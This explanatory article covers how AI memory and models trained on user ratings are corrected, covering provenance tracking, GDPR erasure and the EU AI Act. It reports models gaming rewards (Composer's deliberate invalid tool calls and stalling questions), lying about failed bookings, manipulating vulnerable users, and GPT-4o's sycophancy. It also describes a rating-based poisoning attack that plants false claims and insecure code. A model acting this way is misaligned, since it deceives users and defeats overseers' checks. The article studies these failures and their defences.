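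The perfect recoveries came from simple, scripted messages about one object at a time. P-Mem did worse on natural conversation, giving outdated answers 33.3% of the time when it relied on the values it had saved from the chat histories instead of searching the messages. The small model that extracted the facts often missed changes that people mentioned in passing. P-Mem also sometimes stored the same fact under different names. If it filed "Tom handles invoices" under "Tom's duties" and "Priya handles invoices" under "invoice contact", it would have no link from one to the other.

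The correction that restores the old value can also fail to be saved. In Margalit and colleagues' tests of MemClaw, a filter for duplicate notes could reject a contradictory note before the service had checked for contradictions. "Priya now handles invoices" is worded much like "Priya no longer handles invoices", so such a filter might discard the first note as a repeat of the second.

A cruder method, which *MemTxn* (2026) covers, is to return the whole memory to an earlier state. For the practice, that would restore Priya as the invoice contact but also discard every good correction from the past ten days. It makes more sense when someone discovers within minutes that a faulty import has damaged hundreds of notes.

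### Tracing what came from a note

Restoring one note doesn't change the summary and checklist that the assistant wrote from the wrong version. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or replaced source material in AI agents' memories and then looked at what the agents had derived from it. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available for use.

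Computer scientists have worked on this problem for decades. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores the reasons for each of a reasoning program's beliefs. When the program withdraws a belief, the system also withdraws every belief that relied on it, unless that belief has another reason that still holds. It then repeats the process for whatever relied on the beliefs it withdrew.

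Suppose the assistant has noted that Tom handles invoices and that he prepares the payroll, and has concluded for both reasons that he needs access to the accounts folder. If the invoice note turns out to be wrong, the assistant should keep the conclusion, because the payroll is reason enough. If the invoice note was its only reason, it should withdraw the conclusion.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, apply a similar idea to memory shared by AI agents. Each record lists the records it came from. When somebody withdraws a record, the system follows these links and treats each kind of descendant differently:

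- It revokes beliefs that came from the withdrawn record.
- It takes summaries, profiles and shared copies out of use until the agent can rebuild them from sources that remain valid.
- It marks reversible actions for a compensating step, such as cancelling a booking, and lists irreversible ones as harm that has already happened.

Unlike Doyle's system, MemTX revokes a derived belief even if another source also supports it. The assistant would then have to establish again that Tom needs access to the accounts folder.

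MEMOREPAIR withdraws everything affected before it starts rebuilding, so no agent can use a wrong summary in the meantime. With complete records of which items came from which, this reduced the share of affected items still available to zero. The design guarantees that result, so the rebuilding rates are more informative. On a set of software-tool tasks, the system produced a valid replacement for 45.1% of the repairable items after a correction, but only 22.4% after a deletion. On another set of tasks, the figures were 33.1% and 5.1%. A correction supplies a new value to rebuild from, so "Priya handles invoices" is more useful to the assistant than "forget that Tom handles invoices".

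All these methods depend on a complete record of what the assistant used, which is harder to obtain from a language model than from Doyle's program. A language model may draw on anything in its context window, and nobody can reliably tell which parts affected a particular sentence. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, take the cautious approach of treating everything the model saw as a source. If an assistant writes a note with *f* messages in view and users later withdraw a random share *p* of all messages, the note survives with a probability of about

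(1 − *p*)^*f*

When users withdraw 1% of messages, a note written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 27% for one written from 130. In the researchers' main test, forgetting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of notes when the model summarized whole sessions and 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time. The shorter notes also led to better answers. An assistant that writes many small notes is easier to correct than one that keeps rewriting a long profile.

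A memory system that records only the sources an agent declares can miss some. In one group of MemTX's tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source. Every memory system failed every case with every model, because none had a link between the summary and its source.

### Repairing what the assistant did

Even with a perfect record, an assistant can't unsend an email. MemTX records that somebody needs to take compensating steps, but doesn't take them itself. At the practice, a useful record would list the six invoices and the message to the laboratory, with a proposed remedy for each. Priya could then approve the remedies instead of searching through two weeks of messages.

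MemTX also tries to prevent irreversible mistakes by blocking actions such as refunds and outgoing emails while a record awaits confirmation. In 24 simulated refund cases, it was the only one of nine systems that caused no wrong refunds with any of the five models tested. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, another system matched it on the general tests but caused harm in a quarter of the refund cases. The researchers wrote these tests around the failures that MemTX addresses, so the results don't show how it would perform in an ordinary business.

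Even under its strictest setting, MemTX requires only that the memory contain at least one fully checked record before an irreversible action, and that record needn't relate to the action. A confirmed note about opening hours could satisfy the requirement for a payment. An assistant should instead check the note that the action relies on.

### The rights to rectification and erasure

In the European Union, undoing a note can be a legal duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, including a note such as "Tom handles invoices". The duty falls on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the information. This will usually be the employer for a workplace assistant, or the company that provides the assistant for a personal account.

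Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate information about themselves corrected without undue delay, and incomplete information completed. The right belongs to the person the note describes, so Priya can demand a correction even though she has never used the assistant and the receptionist wrote the note. Under Article 18, she can also ask the controller to restrict use of the note while it checks a disputed fact, which resembles marking the note as disputed.

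Article 17 gives people the right to have information erased in some circumstances, such as when the controller no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent that was the only legal basis for using it. The right has exceptions, so Priya can't have her name removed from old invoices if tax law requires the practice to keep them. That requirement wouldn't justify keeping an unnecessary note about her operation in the assistant's memory.

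The controller normally has one month to respond, and up to three for complex or numerous requests. Under Article 19, it must also report the correction or erasure to anyone it disclosed the information to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the practice gave the laboratory the wrong contact, it would normally have to send the right one as well as change its own note.

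These duties apply to summaries and inferences about a person as well as the original remark. Current systems are poor at finding all of this material. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems with 135 requests to forget something, such as a home address or everything about a user's health. No system passed every measure on more than 1.5% of the requests, and most never did. They left information that simple attempts could still extract, or deleted far more than the user had asked.

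*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) reports the same weakness in commercial assistants. Copilot continued to refer to a sensitive fact after the user had removed it from "Saved memories", because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, a user deleted the messages that mentioned living in Paris, but other replies in the chat still revealed the location.

Deleting the original message achieves little if a summary repeats it. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that when only the original was deleted, the information was about as recoverable from the summary as if nothing had been deleted. Rewriting the summary from the remaining messages, deleting the summary, or replacing the relevant part with a marker each solved the problem in that test.

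Deleted text can also remain in backups and files. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. In their main experiment, an attacker with access to all the files and current encryption keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. Giving every note its own key reduced this only to 67, because derived notes still contained the secrets. The researchers' system, Linera, encrypts each note with a key that depends on the keys of its sources. Destroying a source's key makes everything derived from it unreadable, including copies in old backups. The attacker recovered no secrets from Linera.

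Linera can't remove a fact that the user also stated in another message or that somebody has already copied elsewhere. It deals only with stored notes. Removing information from a model's weights is a separate and harder problem.

Erasure conflicts with the version history that makes mistakes easy to reverse. P-Mem never deletes anything, so it would keep Priya's remark about her operation even after she withdrew it. When somebody corrects an ordinary mistake, an assistant can keep the old value for a limited period, perhaps until the practice has closed that month's accounts. But when somebody has a right to erasure, the assistant should destroy the content, including old versions and copies in summaries, and keep at most a record that it deleted something on that date.

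## Corrections trained into a model that everyone uses

In March 2016, Microsoft put a learning chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Tay was soon replying to users with racist and sexist messages and claiming that the Holocaust never happened (Ingram, 2016). Microsoft said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns".

Today's developers instead collect ratings and conversations, train a new version of the model on them and release it to everyone. Preference tuning changes a model's weights so that answers people rated well become more likely. OpenAI doesn't train on data from business workspaces by default, so a correction from the dental practice would probably reach the weights only if a staff member had typed it into a personal account.

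### From a thumbs-down to new weights

The details differ between companies, but the process usually has five steps:

1. Collect: the developer gathers prompts, the model's answers and signs of what users thought of them, such as ratings.
2. Score: software turns these signs into a number for each answer, called a reward. Developers often train a second model, a reward model, to predict how users would rate an answer, so that it can also score answers nobody has rated.
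3. Update: the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. Test: the developer runs fixed tests on the new version and may run an A/B test, which gives it to some randomly chosen users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.
5. Release: the new version replaces the old one.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how likely users are to give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95. However, the reward model mainly measured positive tone, so its designers recommend using it only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

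Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on thumbs ratings. One of them is called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, give its formula for each rated answer as

loss = 1 − σ(*f* × β × (*r* − *z*))

The loss is a number that training is meant to reduce. *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. *r* is the logarithm of the new version's probability of giving that answer divided by the old version's. *z* adjusts for how far the model as a whole has moved from the old version, and β controls how sharply the loss responds.

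Suppose β = 1, *z* = 0, and a user gave an answer a thumbs-up. If the old and new versions are equally likely to give that answer, *r* is 0 and the loss is 0.5. If the new version is twice as likely to give it, the loss falls to 0.33. For a thumbs-down, the loss falls to 0.33 when the new version is half as likely to give the answer. The training program makes many small changes to the weights, each of which reduces the average loss over a batch of ratings.

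### What the weights don't record

A saved note can record its writer, scope and provenance, but KTO uses only the prompt, the answer and the rating for each example. A developer may keep a separate record of who gave each rating, but the formula doesn't use it. A dentist's thumbs-down on an answer about doses therefore counts the same as one from someone who has never heard of the drug.

Training also loses the scope of a correction. If a receptionist gives a thumbs-up when the assistant sends a quote without asking the manager, training makes that behaviour more likely in response to similar prompts. Nobody specifies whether "similar" means quotes at this practice, quotes anywhere or anything that needs approval. The developer can find out how far the change has spread only by testing the new version.

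Removing a single rating is harder than deleting a note, because each update combines the effects of thousands of ratings on the same weights. The weights alone don't show how much any one rating contributed. Even with a perfect log of every contribution, subtracting an early rating wouldn't remove its effect on later training, because later ratings concern answers from the model it helped change.

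The only certain way to remove a rating's effect on a model is to go back to a version that predates the rating and repeat the training without it. Researchers have developed methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that they remove the effect completely. A developer can at least record which ratings went into each version and leave withdrawn ones out of the next full training run. This matters most for text that contains personal details and for groups of ratings that promote the same falsehood.

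Developers can undo a whole update far more easily by restoring the previous version, but this rollback also removes every improvement that came with the update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

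The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

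Users' ratings can be a useful signal and still lead a model to flatter users if they count for too much of the reward. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer scores higher once ratings make up more than a third of the total. OpenAI did not publish its real weightings.

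OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its fixed tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI released the update because users had reacted to it positively, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because thumbs ratings are one of the measures OpenAI uses in its A/B tests. If training rewards a model for thumbs-up, a higher rate of thumbs-up shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the answers are better.

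The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On May 2, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

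This account is good evidence of what the tests missed, since it is unflattering to the company. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without each change to measure how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also said that the assistant's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The later benchmarks on saved notes showed much stronger effects in other models.

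### Cursor's five-hour cycle

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year. Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, can release an improved version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method, which uses reinforcement learning (RL), or training a model with rewards. Cursor made the method public in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS.

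In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates all of the model's weights, runs a set of coding tests and releases the new version if it hasn't become significantly worse. Cursor trains on real users because people are much harder to simulate than computers.

The speed also ensures that the ratings in each cycle concern answers from the version in training, or one very close to it. With older data, Cursor would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. Even fresh data is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress, so one programmer's reaction has little influence on its own.

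In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or a margin of error. The figures also describe an older model, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has moved on to Composer 2 and 2.5.

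Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One involved tool calls, which it has to write in a particular format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

The other method Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, which was harder to recognize because it looked polite. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many, and the share of replies that contained edits began to drop sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

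Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work will object. That is probably true of a model that stops editing, but it is less true of faults that users can't see. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, while a security flaw can go unnoticed in a project for years.

Fast updates also mean that a rollback undoes more. OpenAI took about three days to recognize the problem with GPT-4o. At Cursor's top speed, up to 14 new versions could follow a faulty one in that time, each trained from the one before. Going back to the last good version would discard everything the model had learned since. Cursor could then retrain on the data it had collected, but those data would include reactions to the faulty versions.

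### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Before the GPT-4o update, models in a simulation had already learned both to flatter users and to hide failures. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained small models on thumbs ratings from simulated users. Before this training, their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the test situations.

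| Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | To encourage the habit |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | To say that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

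Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (another name for weights) also developed it.

In the situations about harmful habits, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users reward bad advice. When 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognize them from how they described themselves, and encouraged their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. An invented set of ratings shows why training favours this behaviour.

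| What the model does | Thumbs-up from the 98% | Thumbs-up from the 2% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone's bad habits | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting the 2% gets the most approval, but it raises the overall rate by only about one percentage point. A developer who watched only the average would see a slight improvement.

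Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxic language were no different from before. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data, so the developer could have wrongly concluded that the model was safer.

The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged users from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

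All the users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show what training can produce under certain ratings, not how often real people give such ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one situation was unrealistic because users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience. They argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real users would reward bad advice.

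Later events support part of their warning. Five months after they published it, GPT-4o became more sycophantic in a release that used real users' ratings, although OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people. Composer's broken tool calls resemble the booking task, since in both cases the model kept a failure from lowering its score. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed, but did not test whether training on users' ratings causes manipulation.

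### Planting false claims with ordinary ratings

Users can also try to change a model deliberately. Hillel and colleagues tested an attacker who, like any ordinary user, can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the model's answers or edit its training data. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes a true one, then rates the false answers up and the true ones down.

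The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples. The attacker supplied 200 of them (10%), and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers also checked the results on a second 7-billion-parameter model.

In multiple-choice tests, the attack raised the share of questions on which the model chose false statements about invented creatures from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who ran only that test would not have noticed the attack.

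Adding honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 of the attacker's examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the number of false examples matters more than their share, because the attacker's examples all push the model in the same direction while the ordinary ones concern other subjects. If so, a large developer can't rely on having a lot of data for protection. But the test didn't include honest users rating answers about the same news, and many such ratings would have countered the attacker's.

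The attack worked much less well on open-ended questions, which are closer to what people ask an assistant. When the model had to write its own answer, it went back to what it had known before, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples came from the attacker. In a preliminary test where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the model gave false answers 16% of the time, but a real service would be unlikely to get half of its ratings from one attacker.

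The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of open-ended answers after only the standard 200 examples. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already write the code both ways, so the ratings only had to make the insecure way more likely. By that reasoning, an attacker would find it easier to make an assistant careless about something it already does in several ways, such as asking for approval, than to teach it a new false claim about a painkiller.

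The reported effects also depended on the training method. With another method, DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, they were only 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers.

These were small models, and companies may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. But Hillel and colleagues found that GPT-5, a much stronger model, produced the false version in 43% of attempts, so the attacker could get false answers to rate. They couldn't train GPT-5 on the ratings, so the study doesn't show whether the rest of the attack would work on it.

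A developer has some simple defences. It can limit how many ratings from one account enter the training data, discard ratings of answers whose wording the user supplied, and look at all of a user's ratings together, as the most effective SafetyMix filter did. An attacker with many accounts could get around the limit, so the developer should also test the new version on open-ended questions about any subject that suddenly attracts many ratings.

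### A separate set of weights for each person

A developer could keep one user's ratings from affecting other users by training a separate adapter for each person. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains without changing the main model. The software would load a person's adapter whenever that person used the assistant.

Adapters are small because they don't store a new value for every weight. A typical table of weights in a model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common type of adapter, represents the change to that table as the product of two thin tables. If these are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the full table.

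Suppose the main model has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. An adapter with 0.4% as many weights would take up 64 megabytes. The table compares one shared model with a separate adapter for each of a million users.

| | One model for everyone | An adapter for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 16 gigabytes | 64 terabytes, plus the shared model |
| Training | One large run on everyone's ratings | A million small runs with little data each |
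| Whom a mistaken rating can affect | Every user | One user, and anyone who relies on that user |
| Removing one rating | Repeat the training without it | Retrain one adapter without it |
| Removing all of one person's ratings | Repeat the training without them | Delete one file |
| Releasing a new main model | Nothing more to store | Usually retrain every adapter |

A large company could afford the storage, since a million complete copies of the model would take up 250 times as much. The lack of data is a bigger problem. A receptionist who rates two answers a week would need about 19 years to produce the 2,000 examples that Hillel and colleagues used in one training run. Cursor's experience also suggests that feedback from real use is too noisy to learn from in small amounts. A developer could add edits and follow-up messages to the ratings, but would then have to infer what most of them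 meant.

An adapter keeps one user's ratings from affecting other people only if the developer doesn't also train the shared model on those ratings. If the developer does, deleting the adapter doesn't undo the ratings' effect on the shared model.

Keeping each person's ratings separate can also make flattery worse for that person. Williams and colleagues expect the manipulation they found to become stronger when each user has their own adapter. A shared model has to learn which users reward bad advice, while an adapter would learn only from its own user's ratings, with nobody else's to balance them.

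A saved note seems better than an adapter for almost anything a person can put into words. The user can read a note such as "call me Sam" and correct or delete it without changing other notes, while an adapter is a file of numbers. Adapters might be more useful for habits that are hard to describe, such as how somebody likes their letters to flow.

A developer could also train one adapter for a whole organization, which would provide more data. Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations, though it hasn't said that it will use adapters. At the dental practice, each person's ratings would then affect the assistant's responses to all eight staff, as corrections do in a shared store of notes, but Priya would have no notes to inspect.

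### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about a dental practice's opening hours would not normally be high-risk. But CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that a company that builds a recruitment tool on top of a general assistant becomes responsible for a high-risk system.

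Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops that remain. For example, a recruitment tool might learn from the ratings of recruiters who prefer applicants resembling the current staff. The tool ranks such applicants higher, so recruiters see and approve more of them, and the tool learns from those approvals. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, which would cover an attack with false ratings.

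Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass an assessment before its release, and a substantial change requires a new one. Learning from users doesn't count as a substantial change if the provider determined the changes beforehand and the original assessment covered them, according to *Recital 128*, part of the law's explanatory introduction. CERRE adds that the system must stay within the limits set in that assessment. A provider could therefore update a high-risk system every few hours, but it would have to specify in advance how much the system's behaviour may change. Providers must also monitor their systems after release, partly to catch risks that emerge from continued learning, according to *Recital 155*.

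An update that stays within its own limits can still cause problems in other systems that depend on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first system learns from newer patients, its scores change meaning, and the alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. A business that builds on a shared assistant faces a similar risk whenever the developer retrains the model.

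None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if it doesn't. The regulation doesn't specify whether months of learning from users' ratings would count as a significant design change.
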